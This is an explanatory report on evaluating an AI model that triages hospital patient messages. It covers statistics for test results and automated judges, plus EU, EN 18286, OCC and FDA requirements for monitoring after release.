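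Its eight recommendations work as a checklist for anyone who builds a test. The right-hand column applies them to the hospital.

| Recommendation | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Write down what "urgent" means and what it leaves out |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Check that the assistant isn't losing points for the layout of its answers |
| Build a representative dataset | Draw messages at random, including very short ones |
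| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | If the messages come from another hospital, say how its patients differ |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some messages that the provider never sees |
| Compare models statistically | Report the uncertainty in each version's sensitivity |
| Analyse the errors | Read the missed messages and look for a common cause |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Explain how the test relates to harm to patients |

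The reviewers applied the list to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They judged its scores a generally valid measure of school mathematics but found less support for using them to measure logical reasoning.

### What accuracy on a single try leaves out

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built to measure how far accuracy on a single try overstates consistency. Its 544 questions are fairly easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers put every question to 18 models six times, then used the results to calculate how likely a model was to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 times out of 16.

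This measure is strict. If a model gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right, its single-try accuracy is 96%. But the family scores only 33%, because four answers drawn at random from the six for the question with the wrong answer are all correct only a third of the time.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. If their mistakes had been independent, the strict score would have been about 61%, but the mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time. The rest came from questions that it sometimes got right, and asking again can help only with those.

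The choice of measure can change how far apart two products look. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure. Evaluating an agent that must complete 16 steps without a mistake requires something like the strict measure. The hospital can keep single-try sensitivity as its main metric because its patients mostly write once, but it should also test variants, since two patients with the same symptoms will describe them differently.

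Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had got wrong, so the benchmark concentrates on known weaknesses and the 85.8% is not an everyday success rate. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them on repeated tries or on the variants, so the results don't show that people are more consistent.

### Agreement between raters

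The hospital's specification did not cover the assistant's draft replies. To check them, the hospital defines an unsafe reply as one that could harm the patient if a nurse sent it unchanged. Two nurses then separately rate the same 1,000 replies.

| | Nurse B: safe | Nurse B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A: safe | 930 | 25 | 955 |
| Nurse A: unsafe | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Total | 955 | 45 | 1,000 |

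The nurses agree on 950 replies, or 95%. Most of this agreement would arise by chance, because both call nearly everything safe. If each nurse picked 45 replies at random to call unsafe, they would still agree on 0.955 × 0.955 + 0.045 × 0.045, or 91.4%. *Cohen's kappa* removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.95 − 0.914) ÷ (1 − 0.914) ≈ 0.42.

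A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The nurses' kappa was 0.42 because they agreed on only 20 of the 70 replies that at least one of them called unsafe. The unsafe rate could be anywhere from 2% to 7%, depending on how a doctor settles the other 50. Before rating more replies, the hospital should find out why the nurses disagreed and correct the guide.

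Kappa depends on how common each answer is, so a fixed pass mark can mislead. If half of the replies were unsafe and the nurses still split evenly on 50 of them, kappa would be 0.90. Kappa also depends on the number of categories. When Kelly and colleagues had two automated judges sort models' mistakes by cause, the judges agreed on only 84% of cases, but kappa was 0.81 because chance agreement among many causes is low. Publishing the whole table along with kappa is safest.

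Low agreement between reviewers also weakens published research. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a statistic similar to kappa. The review's figures on matters of judgement, such as whether a definition is contested, are therefore less precise than they appear.

High agreement among raters doesn't show that they are right. Two nurses with the same training may overlook the same dangerous drug interaction.

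### Validating an automated judge and correcting its count

Nurses can't read every reply, so the hospital has an AI model judge them. The judge also needs to be validated, so nurses label a sample of replies without seeing its verdicts, and the hospital compares the verdicts with the labels to calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Unsafe replies are rare, so the hospital may have to add some to the sample from its incident records. The added replies should resemble the unsafe replies that occur in ordinary use.

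Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and flags 8% of 10,000 replies as unsafe. The true rate is lower, because many of the flags are false alarms. The flagged share is made up of unsafe replies that the judge catches and safe replies that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

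true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 3.5%.

Of 10,000 replies, about 353 are unsafe, and the judge flags 318 of them. It also flags 482 of the 9,647 safe replies, so about 60% of its flags are false alarms.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to automated judges. It rests on three assumptions:

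- The human labels are correct. With a kappa of 0.42, the nurses' labels would not yet be good enough.
- The judge does better than guessing, which means that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%.
- The judge makes errors at the same rates on the replies being counted as on the labelled sample.

The true rate may differ between the two sets of replies. If it rose to 10%, the judge would flag 13.5% of replies and the formula would correctly return 10%. A hospital that instead assumed that 40% of flags were still genuine would estimate 5.4%.

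When unsafe replies are rare, the estimated rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If that were 94% instead of 95%, the same 8% would imply a true rate of 2.4%, and at 97% it would imply 5.7%. Lowering sensitivity from 90% to 80% would only raise the estimate from 3.5% to 4%. The hospital should therefore have nurses label many more safe replies than unsafe ones, about eight to one under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the work.

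Using a judge may not reduce the amount of labelling people have to do. Lee and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one, in which people label the same number of randomly chosen cases without a judge. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, the simpler method would have been more precise than their method with any of the seven judges tested. On another benchmark, their method did better with one of the judges than people did alone. By the same calculation, the hospital would get a less precise result with its judge than from people alone, because unsafe replies are so rare. The judge is still useful for finding replies that a nurse should read.

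The formula gives a negative rate when the judge flags a smaller share of replies than its false alarm rate, here 5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a judge with a specificity of 96.8% and sets negative results to zero. Defects can still be present when the estimate is zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a commercial system whose judge reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. If a judge never flags any defects, no formula can recover the ones it missed, so people have to read some of the replies it passed.

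The hospital also can't assume that a judge validated on version 1 of the assistant is equally good on version 2. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The hospital's judge scores 0.85 on this measure. On biology questions, one judge in the paper scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. When Fiedler used a single set of labels to correct the scores of both models, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The hospital should label replies from each version and compare the judge's error rates on them before it compares the versions.

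### When the judge changes

Suppose the company behind the judge releases an update, and the judge's specificity falls from 95% to 90%. The assistant hasn't changed, but the judge now flags 12.8% of replies. If the hospital keeps using the old error rates, its corrected estimate rises from 3.5% to 9.2%, and the hospital may start looking for a nonexistent fault in the assistant.

Replacing an AI judge with a newer model often shifts the scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges score 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. Scores shifted in all five pairs, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Every judge's scores had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with human scores, even though the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average, so correlation alone would not have revealed how much the judges differed.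 Averaging several scores from the same judge made the result more stable but no more accurate.

A new version of a judge model may be more lenient or stricter than the old one, and the average score can hide worse problems. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested updates to three open models as judges of research proposals. One became more lenient, and one showed some signs of becoming stricter. The third gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of its top picks changed. Zhang and Yang propose first running a new judge on a fixed set of cases, which takes about 200 calls, and acting on the result.

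| Result on the fixed set | What to do |
|---|---|
| Scores shift but the order of the cases stays the same | Recalibrate the new scores |
| Cases change places more than they do when the old judge repeats the test | Score everything again with the new judge |
| Most cases get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

They tested few updates, and their cut-offs are only a proposal, but the check takes little effort. In Sunkavalli's study, rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, though the smallest shift would have needed about 100. The hospital's judge only answers "safe" or "unsafe", so the hospital should recalculate sensitivity and specificity on its labelled replies. It will need several hundred safe replies to notice a small drop in specificity.

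Changing the judge's prompt can have the same effect as changing its model. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated a change of judge by keeping the model and telling it to score more strictly. The hospital should therefore record the judge's exact model version and prompt with every result, and run the old and new judges on the same replies before switching. It shouldn't count on being able to return to the old judge later. Sunkavalli lost access to one of the 12 judges partway through the study when the provider withdrew it.

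## How many test cases a claim needs

Suppose the hospital tests version 2 of the assistant on 400 urgent messages, and it catches 384, or 96%. The specification requires at least 95%, but another 400 messages might have given 94% or 98%. The score is an estimate of the share the assistant would catch of all the urgent messages it could receive, and 400 cases are too few to show that that share is at least 95%.

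### Why the score would change

Some of the variation comes from which messages the hospital happened to sample. Some comes from the assistant, which may sort the same message differently on another try. The rest comes from the raters, because other nurses might have called different messages urgent.

Running each message several times reduces only the error that comes from randomness in the assistant's output. If the assistant always misses the same 4% of messages, repeats add no information. If it has a 96% chance of catching each message on every try, five tries per message are as informative as five times as many messages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case between these extremes, in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score (the square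 of its typical error) by a third, but no number of tries can cut it by more than two-thirds. Unless the assistant has the same chance of catching every message, running 400 messages five times each gives less information than running 2,000 separate messages once.

Testing on more messages doesn't settle a disagreement about what counts as urgent. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found the same limit with automated judges that rate answers on a scale. With a single judge, reliability levels off as questions are added. On one benchmark, two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77, and one judge could not reach a slightly higher target with any number of questions. The limit almost disappeared when the judges instead chose the better of two answers, but a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

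Ignoring the variation that comes from judge choice and prompt wording can make a result look far too precise. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calculated standard errors, the usual measure of an estimate's typical error, with and without this variation. Leaving it out made the standard errors 53% to 70% smaller, so the true margins of error were two to three times as wide as they appeared.

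### The interval around 96%

A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For a share such as sensitivity, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.96 and n = 400, the interval runs from 93.6% to 97.5%. The interval includes values both above and below the 95% threshold, so the test doesn't show whether the assistant meets it.

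Miller recommends a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 94.1% to 97.9%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects to using it with fewer than a few hundred cases. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also warns against using bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test results, with fewer than 100 cases. With thousands of cases, the choice of formula makes little difference.

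Small groups have much wider intervals. If 80 of the 400 messages come from patients who aren't fluent in the hospital's main language and the assistant catches 77 of them, its sensitivity for this group is also about 96%, but the interval runs from 89.5% to 98.7%. The specification sets the 95% threshold for each group, so each group needs a large enough sample of its own.

### Cases needed to show 95%

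The *power* of a test is its chance of showing that a claim is true when it is. Evaluators often aim for 80%. Miller's sample-size formula for comparing two models, adapted to compare one system with a threshold, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d².

The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, p is the true sensitivity, and d is its distance from the threshold. If the true sensitivity is 96%, d is 0.01 and the hospital needs about 3,000 urgent messages. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed if the hospital requires the lower end of the Wilson interval to be above 95%, as the last column shows.

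| True sensitivity | Urgent messages needed, by the formula | Needed if the Wilson lower limit must be above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | About 3,000 | About 3,500 |
| 97% | About 570 | About 810 |
| 98% | About 170 | About 330 |

The number of test cases a claim needs depends most on how far the assistant's performance is from the threshold. A provider whose assistant only just meets the threshold needs a very large test to prove it, and may find it cheaper to improve the assistant.

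Finding the urgent messages also takes a lot of work. Only 2% of messages are urgent, so a random sample would need about 150,000 messages to include 3,000 urgent ones, and two nurses would have to rate each message. As long as nurses still read the routine pile every day, their ordinary work would turn up 3,000 urgent messages in 15 days. But nurses who know which pile a message came from are not the independent raters the specification requires.

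The contract should specify whether the score itself or the lower end of its interval has to reach 95%. If only the score has to, an assistant with a true sensitivity of 94% would pass a 400-message test almost one time in four. If the lower end has to, an assistant would need to catch 389 of the 400, and one with a true sensitivity of 96% would pass only about one time in eight. The stricter rule shifts risk from patients to the provider, and the hospital has reason to prefer it because it plans to stop same-day checks of the routine pile.

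### Comparing two versions

If the hospital only wants to know whether version 2 is better than version 1, it should run both on the same messages, so that neither gets easier ones, and compare the results message by message. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems need to differ by 11 percentage points before an unpaired comparison can rule out chance (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). Pairing the answers and averaging several tries reduces this to between two and four points.

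Suppose version 1 caught 376 of the 400 messages and version 2 caught 384. If version 2 caught eight messages that version 1 missed and missed none that version 1 caught, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If it caught 12 new messages but missed four that version 1 caught, the probability would be about 8%, which is above the usual 5% limit. The two scores are the same in both cases, so the hospital needs the results for individual messages to tell which case it has.

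Passing this test at the 5% level requires at least six disagreements, all in the same direction. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) applies the rule to 48 software tasks, where six disagreements amount to a gap of 12.5 percentage points. Real agents each solve some tasks that the other fails, so 80% power required a true gap of 20.7 points. A leaderboard based on so few tasks can't establish which of two similar products is better.

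### When cases are related

The calculations so far assume that each message is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose only 100 patients agree to take part in the test, and the hospital uses four urgent messages from each. A patient who describes symptoms vaguely may do so every time, so the assistant may miss several of that patient's messages for the same reason.

The *intraclass correlation* measures this similarity. It is 0 if the results for one patient's messages are no more alike than those for different patients', and 1 if all of a patient's messages have the same result. With m messages per patient and a correlation of r, the variance grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

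1 + (m − 1) × r = 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9.

The 400 messages therefore carry as much information as about 210 unrelated ones (400 ÷ 1.9). The interval around 96% widens to between 92.4% and 97.9%, and the number of messages needed to show 95% rises from 3,000 to about 5,700.

The correlation varies greatly between tests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.74 on a benchmark that generates school mathematics problems from templates, but only about 0.04 on a benchmark of software tasks from 12 code repositories. On the mathematics benchmark, the score's standard deviation across samples was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 100 problems from ten templates. With ten templates, nominal 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only about half the time.

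An evaluator can estimate the correlation from earlier results before choosing a sample. This is especially useful when a test has only a few sources, because they provide too little information about how much sources differ.

Taking one message from each of 400 patients would avoid the problem, but it would give too little weight to patients who write often, and they may be the sickest. Qiu found a similar bias in the software tasks, where giving large and small repositories the same chance of selection lowered the average score by three to four points. The hospital's random sample of all messages avoids this bias, and with 10,000 messages a day, the sample should contain few from the same patient.

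### When a test finds no failures

Suppose nurses check 1,000 randomly chosen replies and find none that recommends a dangerous dose. The simple formula above gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which is clearly wrong. If the true rate of dangerous replies is p, the chance of finding none in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n.

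If nurses check 1,000 replies and find no dangerous drafts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. The assistant drafts 10,000 replies a day, so that result is compatible with up to 30 dangerous drafts a day. To lower the bound to one a day, nurses would have to check 30,000 replies without finding any. A single failure among the 1,000 would raise the bound to about 0.47%. Related cases weaken the result here too, because 1,000 variations on ten questions are not 1,000 independent tests.

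Medical researchers use this *rule of three* when no patient has yet suffered a particular complication, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes. The rule is less reassuring for harms that are both severe and very rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any limit on the number of trials, some harms are too rare for a clean result to be informative evidence of safety. Using more varied prompts doesn't remove this problem.

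If only 500 messages a day ask about medicines, and dangerous doses occur only in replies to these, the hospital can learn more from its 1,000 checks by having nurses draw them all from that group. If they found no dangerous doses, the upper bound on dangerous drafts would be about 1.5 a day instead of 30. Nurses could also count every incorrect dose, which is more common than a dangerous one, but the hospital would then need evidence about how often an incorrect dose is dangerous. For the rarest harms, it needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the test, such as having a pharmacist approve any reply that mentions a dose.

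### Fixed benchmarks and the cases they stand for

NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all potential questions similar to them. If the assistant always gives the same answers, its benchmark accuracy on the 400 messages is 96%, with no sampling error. The interval from 93.6% to 97.5% describes its generalized accuracy. A contract that names a fixed test set concerns benchmark accuracy, but the safety of future patients depends on generalized accuracy.

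To estimate generalized accuracy, NIST demonstrates a *generalised linear mixed model*, a method common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. The evaluator runs each system on each question, preferably several times, and fits an equation of roughly this form:

log-odds of a correct answer = capability of the system + easiness of the question.

Log-odds express a probability on a scale without upper or lower limits. The model estimates a separate capability for each system. It treats each question's easiness as a draw from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. Generalized accuracy is the average probability of a correct answer over the whole curve, including questions that weren't in the test.

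Suppose the assistant has a 98% probability of catching an urgent message of typical difficulty, which corresponds to log-odds of 4. If the log-odds vary across urgent messages with a standard deviation of 2, the average probability is only about 93%, because the hard messages lower the average more than the easy ones raise it.

NIST applied the method to 22 leading language models on the benchmarks BIG-Bench Hard, Global-MMLU Lite and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and summarises the findings on its *New Report* page. On GPQA-Diamond, the usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. It was valid for generalized accuracy, but running each question several times narrowed the intervals, and the mixed model narrowed them further. The estimates themselves were similar. Some pairs of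 models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a lead on a published test may not carry over to similar questions.

The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. On the table task, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but their performance varied more between questions. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore gain more from adding questions on the table task and from repeating questions on the fallacy task.

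The narrower intervals depend on further assumptions. If the assistant handles most messages well but nearly always misses those about mental health, a single bell curve would describe the messages poorly. NIST says the method offers some ways to check its assumptions. According to Arawjo, NIST analyzes only right-or-wrong results and concedes that very small benchmarks limit what such methods can do. No statistical model can extend the result to cases unlike those in the test, such as messages during a flu outbreak if the hospital sampled only in summer.

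### What a report must state

A reader can calculate the interval from "384 of 400" but not from "96%". The hospital's report could also include the following details, which readers can't work out for themselves.

| Item | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Sensitivity for all urgent messages from the hospital's patients, not only the 400 tested |
| Counts | 384 caught out of 400, with separate counts for each group |
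| Sampling | Random; the dates covered and the number of patients |
| System | Exact version and settings; one try per message |
| Raters | Two nurses, with a doctor to settle disagreements; how often the nurses disagreed |
| Uncertainty | 95% Wilson interval, 93.6% to 97.5% |
| Pass rule, fixed before the test | Lower end of the interval above 95% |
| Conclusion | The test does not show that the assistant meets the requirement |

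Few published evaluations report everything a reader needs to judge whether they used enough test cases. Anand examined 227 papers from 2024 to 2026 that used AI judges to compare systems. Of these, 70% stated the number of test items, 46% reported any measure of uncertainty, and 20% stated whether anyone had repeated the evaluation. The usual confidence intervals also assume random sampling, but only 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any.

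Basic settings are missing even more often. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

Medical research has similar gaps. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies in the field of radiology*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 246 studies published up to the end of 2024. Only 23% stated how many times the researchers asked the model each question, and 28% gave the exact model version. Reporting did not improve after a checklist for such studies appeared in July 2024, and the share publishing their full prompts fell from 52% to 30%.

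## What regulators and auditors require after release

A test report describes how one version of the assistant performed on one sample of messages. Both the software and the messages can change once the hospital uses the assistant every day, so regulators also require or encourage *post-deployment monitoring*, which is any measurement of a system that is at least partly in real use. EU law gives duties to both the provider and the hospital, and calls the provider's part "post-market monitoring". The United States has no general equivalent, so the rules there depend on whether the system is a medical device or whether a bank or federal agency uses it. Most of these texts call for monitoring, but hardly any name a metric.

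### The provider's monitoring plan

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data, which can come from deployers or other sources, must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy and robustness. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Makers of medical devices, who already have to monitor their products under other EU law, can add the AI elements to their existing monitoring plan.

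The provider describes all this in a monitoring plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation. The original Act told the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that also postponed the high-risk duties, removed the Commission's power to do so. The Commission must instead publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The amendment's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, describe this template as voluntary so that each provider can fit monitoring to its own organisation.

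The flexibility makes products harder to compare. One provider of message-sorting software might track missed urgent messages while another tracks only complaints, so a hospital choosing between them would have no common figure to compare. The guidance may also arrive only three months before the first duties for high-risk systems apply, leaving companies little time to build monitoring into their software.

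Article 15 partly fills the gap by requiring the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. If the assistant's instructions declare a sensitivity of 95%, the obvious plan is to keep measuring sensitivity. A plan that tracked only server uptime and user satisfaction would be hard to defend under Article 72, since neither shows whether the assistant is still as accurate as declared.

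### The hospital's own duties

Under Article 26, the hospital must use the assistant according to its instructions, give trained staff the authority to oversee it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also monitor the assistant's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use" and pass relevant information to the provider. If the hospital has reason to think the assistant may endanger patients even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the assistant and tell the provider and the authority without undue delay.

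How useful this monitoring is therefore depends on the provider's instructions. An instruction to "watch for unusual behaviour" doesn't explain how to do it. Even precise instructions can be useless. Suppose a nurse has to read 200 randomly chosen messages from the routine pile each week. If the assistant meets its target, only about one routine-pile message in 900 is urgent, so in about four weeks out of five the nurse would find no missed messages. The hospital should ask to see the monitoring instructions before it signs the contract, while it can still have them changed.

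### Serious incidents and their deadlines

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms in the table.

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement affecting people in several countries | 2 days |
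| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

These deadlines are maximums, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report sooner if it establishes that the system probably caused the harm or, for a death, if it only suspects this. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. A hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authority.

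Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The firm calls the Commission's draft reporting template extensive and advises companies to keep their documentation up to date, because the deadlines leave little time to assemble it.

Under the amendment, a provider reports to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority if the same company, or companies in the same group, made both the system and the general-purpose AI model it uses. The main exceptions include AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Older guides do not include this change. For example, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, based its guide to incident reports on the June 2024 text of the Act.

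If the assistant is a medical device, Article 73 of the AI Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The provider reports deaths and injuries through the reporting system for medical devices, which has similar deadlines. An example would be a patient who died after the assistant marked their message about chest pain as routine. The provider might have to report under the AI Act if the assistant kept missing urgent messages from patients who write in a second language, because that could amount to unlawful discrimination.

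The EU's Medical Device Regulation also covers some declines in performance. Manufacturers must report a deterioration that might have led to a death or serious harm, even if nobody was hurt, and significant increases in certain less serious incidents. Article 73 of the AI Act applies only once a system has led to one of the harms in the table. If the assistant is not a medical device and begins to miss 20 urgent messages a day instead of 10, no deadline starts until a patient suffers serious harm or someone recognises a breach of rights. Under either law, someone has to notice a decline before the provider can report it, which usually takes routine monitoring.

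### When the EU duties start

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text. The amended timetable follows.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Articles 72 and 73: provider monitoring and incident reports | Formally 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date |
| Guidance and template for the monitoring plan | Due by 2 September 2027 |
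| Classification as high-risk, technical requirements, quality management (Article 17) and deployer duties (Article 26), for the uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The first row can be misleading. Articles 72 and 73 kept their original date because they are in Chapter IX, and the amendment moved only the dates for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1. The most natural reading is that a provider has no duty under Article 72 or 73 until Section 1 applies to its kind of system.

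The assistant could fall under either date. Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients, and a regulator might or might not count sorting ordinary patient messages as triage. The assistant may also be a medical device. Its provider would be safest to plan for December 2027.

Systems sold before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, at which point they must comply in full. Until then, the provider can keep selling them to new customers without taking on the new duties. This spares providers from reworking old products, but it also gives them a reason to put off improvements. A publicly run hospital has more protection, because systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

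### What EN 18286 asks of a provider

EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, sets out the duty to monitor as a list of procedures. The clause numbers here come from CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 enquiry draft. The published standard has different clause numbers, and some of the wording may have changed.

Clause 9.4 requires the provider to monitor each system from its release until nobody uses it. The provider must decide on the scope and objectives of the monitoring, and consider foreseeable misuse, effects on people at particular risk of discrimination, and the other organisations whose help it needs. It must track whether its safety measures work, using "qualitative or quantitative indicators" and feedback from sources that include the people affected. For the assistant, the people affected would include patients as well as nurses. If the provider cannot detect faults without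 the deployer's help, it must put suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions for use.

Clause 9.4.7, the most useful part for measurement, has the provider define what counts as a breach of its quality objectives. The draft lists four forms a definition can take. The examples on the right are invented.

| Form in the draft | What the assistant's provider could write |
|---|---|
| A single event | The assistant marks a message describing chest pain as routine |
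| Several events in a set period | Nurses report more than five late replies to urgent messages in a week |
| A deviation or shift over time | Estimated sensitivity falls three months in a row |
| A tolerance | Specificity may fall below 92% for up to two days during a flu outbreak |

The provider chooses every number. If it set its limit at 20 late replies a week, it would still have a definition, and an assessor could object only by arguing that the limit did not suit the risk.

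For serious incidents, Clause 9.5 requires a process for investigating whether the system caused the harm, and procedures for deployers to report an incident and suspend use. It repeats the limits of two, ten and 15 days but does not specify when the count begins, and it lists only critical infrastructure under the two-day limit. A provider should therefore take its deadlines from the Act. Clause 9.6 requires the provider to correct each fault, look for the cause, and check its other systems for the same fault.

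A provider that follows the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which CEN-CENELEC connects especially with Article 17, on quality management. Article 17 requires, among other things, a monitoring system that follows Article 72 and procedures for reports under Article 73. The presumption therefore helps a provider show that it has these procedures, but the provider must still carry them out, so a report sent on day 20 still breaches Article 73. The presumption does not cover the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15 or the hospital's duties under Article 26.

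### US bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank supervisor, issued a framework on 4 November 2026 for its examiners to use when reviewing banks' use of AI in areas such as credit decisions, payments and customer service. The framework has 16 components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It applies mainly to generative systems and agents, because the OCC has separate guidance for more conventional models.

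According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework's component on performance monitoring suggests that a bank match its metrics, thresholds and reporting to how the system is used. The match depends on the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, how much its results normally vary and how fast it changes. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. For example, an agent that approves refunds could be right 99.9% of the time and still send $1 million to the wrong account, an error that would barely change its average accuracy.

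Testing is a separate component. The OCC places it under assurance, which means evidence that controls continue to work. How much and how often a bank tests, and how independent the testers are, may depend on how important the use is. For example, a bank might run weekly tests with outside help on an agent that makes payments, but let the team that uses a meeting-summary tool test it themselves.

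The OCC framework's repeated "may" is deliberate, because the document sets no enforceable standards. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports. Still, a bank that knows what its examiner will look at has good reason to prepare. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, points out that Congress's auditors found earlier guidance on model risk to be legally a rule. The article supports the regulators' decision to exempt generative AI from guidance that did not fit it, but objects that they put nothing in its place. It argues that examiners will still ask banks how they monitor and test these systems. The OCC framework gives banks a better idea of what examiners will ask, but each bank still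 has to work out its own answers.

### Medical AI in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Normally, a manufacturer that significantly changes a device needs a new review, which is impractical for software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. So in 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, divides a plan into three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

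Suppose the assistant's provider sells it in the United States as a medical device. Its plan could allow retraining every three months, provided that each new version catches at least 95% of urgent messages in every patient group on a test set the developers have never seen. The provider could release any version that met this standard to hospitals without a new review, but it would need one to add a function that recommends drug doses, because the plan does not mention that function.

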